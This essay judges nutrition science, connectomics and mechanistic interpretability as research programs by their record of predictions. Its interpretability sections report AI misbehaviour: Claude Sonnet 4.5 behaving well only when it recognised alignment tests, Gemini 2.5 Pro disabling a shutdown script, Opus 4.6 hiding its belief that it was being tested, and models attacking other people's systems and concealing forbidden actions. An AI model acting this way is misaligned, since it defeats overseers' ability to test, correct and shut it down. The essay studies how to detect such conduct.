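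So the idea does predict something that a list of nutrients doesn't. It is less clear whether it predicts anything beyond what calories per gram and eating speed already predict. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* reanalyzes Hall's 2019 data and finds that lunches and dinners on the unprocessed diet weighed 57 percent more than those on the ultra-processed diet but contained fewer calories, averaging 719 compared with 830. The unprocessed meals had about 1.1 calories per gram and the ultra-processed meals about 2.0. People may have filled up on fruit and vegetables.

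*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 41 people ate two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures that people eat quickly and one with textures that slow them down. Eating rate affected how much people ate throughout the two weeks, although the degree of processing was the same. A complementary experiment would use minimally processed food that is soft, energy-dense and quick to eat. If people overeat it as much as they overeat ultra-processed food, funders should pay for research on texture and energy density and stop treating processing as a cause in its own right.

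## Connectomics judged by these criteria

Connectomics researchers mainly publish maps, whereas economists and nutrition scientists publish claims about causes, which later evidence can contradict. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Most of these connections are synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. A map can contain errors, but it isn't a theory of why an animal behaves as it does, so Lakatos's criteria don't apply to it directly.

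The criteria do apply to the larger program of explaining nervous systems by their wiring. Its hard core is the claim that wiring constrains a nervous system's function so tightly that researchers can infer the roles of individual neurons from the wiring. The protective belt includes assumptions about how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The main rival is to stimulate and record living neurons directly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which presents a map of a whole adult fly brain, acknowledges that efforts to map every neuron and synapse have been controversial.

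### How researchers make a connectome

Researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. According to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), the images must resolve details of a few tens of nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) because neurons' branches are so fine. Software then aligns the images, traces each neuron through them and marks the synapses. It sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two neurons that only touch, so people check and correct its work, a step called proofreading.

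The first connectome was that of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that mapping its 302 neurons took more than ten years. The map published in 1986 still had a major gap in the wiring of one large nerve cord. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* says that earlier attempts at a complete diagram had assumed, without justification, that several mapped neurons were typical of others.

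Maps grew much faster once software did most of the tracing. *Mapping the mind of a fly* (Pipkin, 2020) describes a map of part of the fruit fly's brain, and the FlyWire project published a map of the whole brain four years later. The MICrONS project extended this work to mammals, as *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes how the MICrONS team first recorded how more than 70,000 neurons in a living mouse responded to videos, then sliced and mapped the same tissue.

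| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | several thousand |
| fruit fly, part of the brain | 2020 | over 25,000 | 20 million |
| fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million |
| mouse, 1 cubic millimeter of visual cortex | 2025 | about 60,000 of the excitatory type | 500 million |

In September 2026 a large consortium published the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labor at 44 person-years, or about 3,800 neurons per person-year. The rate for the worm was no more than 30 neurons per person-year, even if one person did all the mapping, so productivity has risen at least a hundredfold.

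Mapping a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would still cost billions of dollars. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. That is $100–300 of proofreading per neuron. The project could take 17 years. Labor per neuron is therefore a natural measure of progress in connectomics, as days of useful forecast are in meteorology.

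A connectome also implies that another animal of the same species will have mostly the same connections, which anyone can test with a second map. The map of the male fly largely confirmed this. Researchers sorted its neurons into 11,710 types that they can identify in other flies, and just under 5 percent of the neurons in its brain are either absent in females or differ between the sexes. About 12 percent of the brain's neurons showed differences in wiring. With so few flies mapped, however, researchers can't easily separate sex differences from individual ones.

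### What the worm's wiring failed to predict

Biologists have had the worm's map for four decades but have not fully explained its behavior. This alone proves little, because for most of that time they had no good way to test the map's implications for the whole network. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do so, using worms engineered so that researchers could activate a single neuron with light and watch the others respond. The team used 113 worms to test 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Signals passed reliably in 6 percent of the tested pairs, by a strict statistical standard.

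They then simulated the same experiment in a model built from the worm's wiring, which allowed for indirect routes as well as direct ones. Pairs with a large predicted response did respond more strongly on average, but the model's predictions of how strongly each pair would respond had an R² below zero. R² is the skill score with the average response as the baseline, so predicting the average for every pair would have been more accurate than the model.

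Wrong guesses about the strength of connections were only part of the problem. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, agreement improved but was still poor. Agreement was also somewhat better in mutant worms that can't properly release certain chemicals outside synapses. These include neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptors. Stimulating the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections, activated several neurons that should not have responded under the model. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared.

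Defenders of the program can add neuropeptides to the protective belt without being ad hoc. Other researchers had already used gene activity to work out which neurons could exchange neuropeptides, and had predicted that a neuron type called AVD would be a hub of this wireless network. AVD did turn up often among the pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides. However, defenders who make this change concede that a wiring diagram leaves out part of what researchers need to know.

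The worm results have limits too. The engineered worms were immobilized during the recordings and much less active than normal worms even when free. The model also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. Randi and colleagues suggest that neuropeptides may matter less in larger brains, where they must drift farther. Later work is mixed. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* has some success with a small group of neurons that control movement, but *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* finds that a wiring-based model groups neurons differently than the measured signals do.

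### Predicting how a fly feeds

The best evidence for the program comes from flies. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated about 127,000 neurons of the FlyWire brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another is proportional to the number of synapses between them. The only adjustable number is the effect of a single synapse, because the other constants came from earlier work.

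A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. In a simulation, Shiu and colleagues activated each of 106 cell types in the feeding region and checked whether a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired. Then they activated the same cell types in living flies.

| Prediction | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| will move | 10 | 1 |
| won't move | 4 | 91 |

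The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. That figure overstates its skill, because only 14 types had any effect, and always answering "won't move" would have been right for 92. Still, the model made 5 errors, compared with 14 for this baseline. Of the 11 types it predicted would move the proboscis, ten did, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that did.

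Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions in all, and 91 percent agreed with experiments. Excluding the 106 predictions above, 84 percent agreed. Some of these predictions concerned neurons whose roles the researchers already knew, so they count as novel only under use-novelty.

To check that the wiring mattered, the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. Simulated sugar activated the motor neuron in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 shuffled versions. This directly tests whether the result depends on the map, but a shuffled brain is an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline would use only which neurons connect directly.

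One experiment on how flies clean their antennae allows that comparison. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Anyone looking only at direct connections would expect both groups to activate it. In the simulation only the first group did so strongly, apparently because the second also excites neurons that inhibit that neuron. Recordings from living flies matched the simulation.

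The most striking success involved taste neurons called Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to mildly salty food. In the model they suppressed feeding instead, but more weakly than bitter taste does, so a fly would still respond to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The prediction that these neurons suppress feeding is novel by Musgrave's standard as well as Lakatos's, because the existing view implied the opposite.

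The model's failures were informative too. Its simulated neurons are silent unless something activates them, so it handles inhibitory neurons badly. It also missed the importance of a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues guessed that it missed this because Usnea works through neuropeptides, and they tested the guess by disabling a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides. This had the same effect as silencing Usnea altogether.

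The fly model's test was also easier than the worm model's. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of neuron pairs across the worm's head, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two circuits whose inputs and outputs biologists already knew. The difference in results is therefore weak evidence that wiring matters more in flies than in worms.

### Predicting what a fly's neurons see

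In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modeled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The wiring map reduced the number of unknown values, such as how quickly each type of cell responds, from more than a million to 734. They set the remaining values by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings of real neurons. They trained 50 networks and focused on the ten that performed the task best.

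They then compared the networks with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. Biologists already knew the preference of 32 cell types, and the networks' median prediction was right for all 32. The network that was best at the task was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that two families of cells, T4 and T5, respond to movement in a particular direction, and that the cells feeding into them do not.

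Comparisons with simpler models show where this accuracy came from. A network with the full map and random values for the unknown numbers also predicted the light and dark preferences well, but it predicted direction preferences poorly. Trained networks did poorly if they included only which *types* of cell connect. Knowing which connections excite and which inhibit mattered most for predicting the light and dark preferences. Lappalainen and colleagues took this information from studies of gene activity, so the accuracy didn't come from electron microscopy alone.

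Nearly all of these successes concern facts that biologists already knew. They count under use-novelty because nobody fitted the networks to those facts, although the researchers chose a circuit and a task they knew belonged together. The predictions for cell types that nobody had yet recorded will be a better test. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, also predicted that six cell types help flies see shapes. A funder can list such predictions with their dates and check them in a few years.

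Researchers can also draw conflicting conclusions from the same map. Almost any two neurons in the fly brain are only a few steps apart, which suggests that signals could spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead models how activity would spread, and finds small circuits that barely affect the rest of the brain. Researchers have to stimulate neurons in living flies to learn which conclusion is right.

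### The microprocessor test

Some neuroscientists doubt that even perfect data would be enough. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tried neuroscience's methods on a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I. Hobbyists and engineers had photographed the chip and traced its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every wire while the chip started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

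Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, because they perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happened to need. A careless researcher might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

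Other methods were similarly misleading. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. A statistical method for finding which regions influence which got some links right but missed an obvious one. Another method picked out the chip's clock, which is important but doesn't explain how the chip computes. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier parable with a similar story, concluded that neuroscience lacks a strong theory of mechanisms.

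Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a microprocessor, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since it is small, has no randomness and allows any experiment. A better objection is that starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so removing one part reveals little about what that part does. Jonas and Kording accept that the results might have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation. Shiu and colleagues did isolate a single behavior, and silencing one neuron at a time was informative.

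The test is also weaker evidence against connectomics than its reputation suggests. Engineers could duplicate the chip perfectly from its wiring diagram because they also knew how a transistor behaves, yet Communications of the ACM reported the conclusion that we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics. Jonas and Kording lacked a way to get from a working copy to an explanation, and they themselves write that connectomics is not useless.

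"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also judged methods by whether they led to a "satisfying" understanding of the chip, which is hard to score. Researchers could improve the test by listing facts about the chip in advance and counting how many each method recovers. AI researchers can do something similar by planting known answers in a model.

### How to credit a map

A map should get credit for predictions that people could not have made as well without it. The studies by Shiu and Lappalainen provide evidence of this because they also test versions of their models with the wiring shuffled or partly removed. Weather satellites earned credit in a similar way in the Southern Hemisphere. Usage figures are weaker evidence. *The mind of a mouse* observes that it is hard to imagine studies of the best-mapped parts of the fly brain that ignore the connectome. Such reliance is a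 good sign, but researchers could rely just as heavily on a map with serious errors if it were the only one.

By this standard, the fly connectome has been a success. The maps are accurate enough to support novel predictions, and the people who make them have become far more productive. The explanatory program is progressive in the fly, though the evidence comes from a few circuits. In the worm, researchers still have to show that adding neuropeptides and other missing details clearly improves the program's predictions.

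This record doesn't settle whether to pay for the next map. *The mind of a mouse* argues for mapping a whole mouse brain and cites the support of an advisory committee that included several of its authors. Mapping a mouse would be riskier than mapping a fly because most neurons in one mouse's cortex have no exact counterpart in another's, so a map of one animal is less useful for experiments on others. A cheaper option is to make smaller, comparative maps. The microscopist Davi Bock, whose lab took the 21 million images behind FlyWire, is leading a $19 million effort to do this for researchers who lack the equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

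A funder could also test the explanatory program in the mouse before spending billions. One team would record neurons in a small piece of cortex, map their wiring, and publish only the map. Other teams would use the map to predict the recordings, and the funder would compare their predictions with those of a model given only each neuron's type and position. If the wiring improves the predictions only slightly, a complete mouse connectome might still be valuable to anatomists, but it would be unlikely to help explain what the cortex does.

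## The record of interpretability research so far

Interpretability researchers start with a complete map of the system they study, while connectomics researchers would need years and billions of dollars to map a mouse brain. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that specify how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Anyone with this file can record every neuron exactly, switch any of them off, and run the model again on the same text. Biologists whose model of the worm fails can reasonably blame chemical signals that their map leaves out. Interpretability researchers aren't missing any such data, so their failures should count somewhat more against them. Their situation is closer to that of Jonas and Kording, who had a perfect map of a microprocessor and still learned little from the usual methods of neuroscience.

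### The core and the belt

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the parts of a trained network and how they cause its behavior. Its hard core is the claim that trained networks contain parts and mechanisms that people can understand. An induction head is one such mechanism. Suppose a language model has read a story that mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and now reaches "Mrs" again. The induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and copies the word that followed it, which makes "Dalloway" the likely continuation. A 2022 paper on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, explored the hypothesis that induction heads are the main way models pick up patterns from the text they are reading.

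The protective belt includes assumptions about what a network's parts are, and researchers first hoped the parts were single neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number called its activation. Ideally, each neuron would respond to one feature, a property of the input such as "this text is in French". But many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. A well-known example in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

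Researchers kept the program's core but changed its protective belt by assuming that a feature is a direction in the activity of many neurons. If a network has two neurons and the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8), neither neuron represents French by itself. The network's representation of French is measured by multiplying the two activations by these numbers and adding the results. Activations of 3 and 4 give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while activations of 4 and −3 give 0, although both neurons are active.

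They also assumed superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can filter out the negative ones. When the first two features are present together, they interfere and each reads only 0.5. This works well, therefore, for features that rarely occur together. Single neurons in such a network will look like arbitrary mixtures of features.

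If networks pack features this way, researchers have to unpack them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activity as a few active components from a very long list. Suppose the two activations are 3.1 and 3.9. Five units of the French direction give (3, 4), which misses each by 0.1. The autoencoder could remove this error by adding another component, but training penalizes active components. Researchers hope that the components that remain active despite this penalty correspond to something meaningful.

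The program originally aimed to understand networks completely. Its positive heuristic is to begin with networks small enough for this to be possible and then move to larger ones, as Newton began with a single planet. Anthropic's researchers built toy models in which they could fully explain polysemantic neurons, then studied a one-layer language model and later the company's large models. Some rivals study models from outside, by testing their behavior and reading their written reasoning. Others look for broad patterns of activity without dividing the network into parts.

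### The test of sparse autoencoders

Superposition was not an ad hoc change, because it implied that a good unpacking method should produce features that are easier to understand than neurons. In 2023 Anthropic's paper *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that a sparse autoencoder had done this for a one-layer model. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders because, as they recall in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they saw a possible way to make any activity inside a model readable.

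Researchers judged autoencoders mainly by two measures. Reconstruction error is the distance between the rewritten activity and the original, and sparsity is how few components are active at a time. Improving one usually makes the other worse, so researchers looked for designs with less error at the same sparsity. To see how much the error mattered, they replaced a layer's activity with the autoencoder's version and checked how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. A common score was

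loss recovered = (loss with the activity deleted − loss with the autoencoder) / (loss with the activity deleted − original loss)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts. Suppose the loss is normally 1.5, rises to 2.0 with the autoencoder, and rises to 11.5 if researchers delete the activity. The score is then (11.5 − 2.0) / (11.5 − 1.5) = 95 percent.

This is a skill score with a very weak baseline, a crippled model, so it sounds better than it is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, used a more demanding comparison by asking how much computing power it would take to train a model to the same loss from scratch. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a whole mechanism takes autoencoders at several layers, which could make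 the damage worse. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though he thought the conversion to computing power was hard to do well.

Even a fair measure of error would not have shown how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful for anything. Nanda and colleagues write that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they learned little about whether the method would fulfill its promise, and that they learned far more once they tried it on practical tasks.

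The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few meaningful components would be more robust than an ordinary one, and so would work better on kinds of text missing from its training data. This risky prediction mostly failed. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott report in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving the method lower priority.

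The usual baseline for a task like this is a linear probe. Researchers record the model's activity for many harmful and harmless requests, then find the single direction that best separates the two groups. Since a probe also represents a feature as a direction, the results count against sparse autoencoders but not against the assumption that features are directions. The autoencoder may have had no good component for harmful intent, or its reconstruction may have lost information needed for classification.

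Sparse autoencoders remained useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. A probe requires examples of a feature, while an autoencoder lists candidate features without them. Researchers used such lists to discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place, to find signs of planning, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

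This was a productive revision of the belt, although it achieved much less than people had hoped in 2023. It yielded new predictions, some of which came true. Google DeepMind's researchers took the failures seriously and moved most of their effort elsewhere. Defenders of candidate genes for depression took much longer to do so.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The clearest practical success came from a simpler method. In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved as well as possible in them, so the tests no longer showed how it would behave elsewhere.

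A team led by Jack Lindsey used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity or subtracting one while the model runs. Researchers commonly find the direction by subtracting the average activity on one kind of text from the average on another. Suppose two neurons average (5, 1) on texts that look like tests and (2, 1) on ordinary texts. The direction is the difference, (3, 0). If the activity during a test is (5, 2), subtracting the direction leaves (2, 2), which is closer to what an ordinary conversation would produce. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0 to about 8 percent.

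The team predicted what the model would do if it did not recognize the test. Nobody could have made this prediction from the test results alone, so the method clearly beat the baseline of reading the model's answers. But 8 percent may not be the true rate. The steering only partly removed the model's recognition of the test, which would make the figure too low, and interfering with a model's activity can also disturb its behavior in other ways.

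The mechanistic program deserves only part of the credit. Researchers had put years of work into sparse autoencoders, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions, but these did not beat simple steering here. Steering also requires no account of how the network's parts produce its behavior. Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, a rival approach that finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons, and that would have led people to expect the same success. By Musgrave's test, the result does little to favor either program.

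### Reading activity in words

In 2026 Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates the activity in a model's middle layers into words. For example, to complete the sentence "The currency of the country that contains Kyoto is the", a model might first work out that the country is Japan and then that its currency is the yen. If so, the lens should show "Japan" in the middle layers, even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

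A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises the model's score for "Japan" by 0.3, the entry for that pair is 3. These rates vary with the text, so the researchers average them over many positions to get one fixed table for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activity by its table shows which words the activity tends to promote.

A few noisy positions can spoil the average. If the rate is 3 at three positions and −25 at a fourth, the average is −4, which has the wrong sign. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that sorts the activity into clusters, computes a table for each, and combines the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their evaluations, the new lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They present the result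 as preliminary, but their version incorporates an improvement to the original lens that other researchers had already published, so the results had begun to accumulate within the year.

Another new tool describes a model's internal activity in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activity pattern in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed Anthropic was testing it but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines.

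The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description could sound plausible and still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. These checks matter more than how well the descriptions read, because a fluent account of what a model was thinking could easily persuade people.

Both tools rely on the assumption that a network's activity has content people can read. But they would work even if the network had no separable parts, so they support a weaker claim than the hard core. They would count as revisions of the belt if they helped someone explain a mechanism. For now, researchers mostly use them instead to find out what a model represents at a given moment.

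### Can anyone understand something this complex?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the program's core is probably wrong. They argue that large networks are complex systems, whose behavior comes from many weak interactions, and that scientists study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by listing each neuron's contribution. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind could capture what they do. They suggest that if one could, engineers would not have needed such a large model.

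They also list methods that disappointed people. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021 researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used different texts. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's performance less well.

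This list shows that first impressions in the field are unreliable. It is weaker evidence against the core, because saliency maps don't identify parts of a network and interpretability researchers themselves ran many of the tests that exposed these failures. The weather analogy doesn't support Hendrycks and Hiscott much either. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into small volumes and use physical laws to calculate how each affects the next. Their success is better evidence about how large the parts should be than against looking for parts.

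The argument about length fails for explanations of single behaviors. Shiu and colleagues simulated most of a fly's brain, but could describe in one sentence how one type of taste neuron affects the fly's feeding. The objection about rare cases is harder to answer because, as Hendrycks and Hiscott point out, a short explanation leaves out exceptions, and dangerous behavior may well be among them.

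In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts 2025), published in August 2025, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts replies to skeptics of this kind. He argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, since people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists are not discouraged by their harder task. He adds that interpretability has already led to better AI models. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design alternatives to the standard architecture.

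Some of Potts's other examples count as interpretability only under a broad definition. He includes informal analysis of how networks learn, and by that standard almost any careful engineer contributes to the field's record. A funder considering a grant for mechanistic interpretability should ask which of these improvements would have happened without that approach's specific claims about features and mechanisms.

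Potts conceded that interpretability had not really come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and engineers fixed it without any publicly known analysis of the model's mechanisms. Potts said he would rely mostly on adversarial testing to judge a model's risks in the near term, but would invest in interpretability because these tests would inevitably start to fail. The next month, Anthropic published the Sonnet 4.5 results, in which a test failed and researchers had to use the model's internal activity to repair the test. That is a fair success for Potts's forecast, though others had also worried that models would learn to recognize tests.

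### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favor of what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the model. For example, researchers had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro disable a script that would shut it down, sometimes even after they asked it to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and found confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish its math problems and to accept being shut down. When they told the model that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

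Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this broader approach is not mechanistic interpretability. They consider the label unimportant, which is reasonable for a laboratory that wants to solve problems. But the label matters when judging whether mechanistic interpretability is progressing, because success in reading a model's written reasoning is not evidence that networks contain understandable mechanisms.

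The team announced that it had stopped organizing its own research around near-complete reverse-engineering, a goal it judged to be far out of reach. It did not reject the program's core, because it still thought that near-complete reverse-engineering might work with enough time.

Anthropic made a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

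Lindsey points to new needs for interpretability. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models write down less of what they are doing, people who want to catch misbehavior will need to look inside them. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, including cases where its models attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

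These are good reasons to want interpretability, but they don't show whether the old agenda was succeeding. If the decomposition had been going very well, the team might have used it to meet the new needs, so the change is mild evidence that it wasn't. The evidence is only mild because a company under pressure may move people to urgent work whatever the long-term prospects of the old agenda.

Both teams changed their aim after seeing years of results. That would be suspicious if they had done it quietly, but they announced the change, so a funder can score the two aims separately. The narrow program, which tries to break a network down completely into understandable parts, has made new predictions but has few important confirmations. The wide program, which uses a model's internal activity to answer practical questions about the model, has several important confirmations. Someone who asks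 for money to decompose a network completely shouldn't get credit for the steering of Sonnet 4.5, just as the lake ecologists shouldn't get credit for their colleagues' work on coastal waters.

### Were neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, between those two announcements, Nick Cammarata defended the narrow program in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had abandoned single neurons because of a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped discover some of the original evidence for superposition, and he now thinks that he and others misread it.

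Cammarata's evidence begins with InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. When researchers first studied its last layer, they could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural changes that engineers had since adopted for other reasons, and kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the retrained model's last layer are easy to interpret. The result held for versions that differed 300-fold in size. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so a single neuron might respond to all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. The smaller versions did not have more mixed neurons, although they should have if small networks packed unrelated features together for lack of room.

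Cammarata also rejects the standard example of superposition, a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several unrelated neurons for dogs. Researchers had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination of neurons. He found that no later neuron uses the combination, and says that to his knowledge nobody has published a second example of superposition.

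He explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions from its old one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might call the neuron an arbitrary mixture.

His estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Results from 2023 were much lower. In the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable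 by its loosest measure.

Cammarata warns that the 90 percent depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a rater ignores it. At weaker activations, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. A rater who calls such things related can count many different responses as one job. A fairer test would include fake neurons, made by combining the activations of two real neurons chosen at random. If raters found one main job in half of the fakes, the 90 percent would be much less impressive.

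The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the essay while the company discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. MIT Technology Review collected more skeptical reactions, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. Potts, who had defended the field a year earlier, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how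 much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are compatible, because knowing what each part responds to is different from knowing how the parts work together. Jonas and Kording knew exactly what every transistor in their chip did, but that didn't explain how the chip ran *Donkey Kong*.

### The first independent tests

Other researchers soon tested parts of the argument. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they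 sampled.

This supports Cammarata, but Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' contributions with the Jacobian lens. If the lens tends to show only the most prominent concept, it will make neurons seem to represent fewer concepts than they do. They also did this work in a fellows program at Anthropic, so it is independent of Goodfire but not of the people who built the lens.

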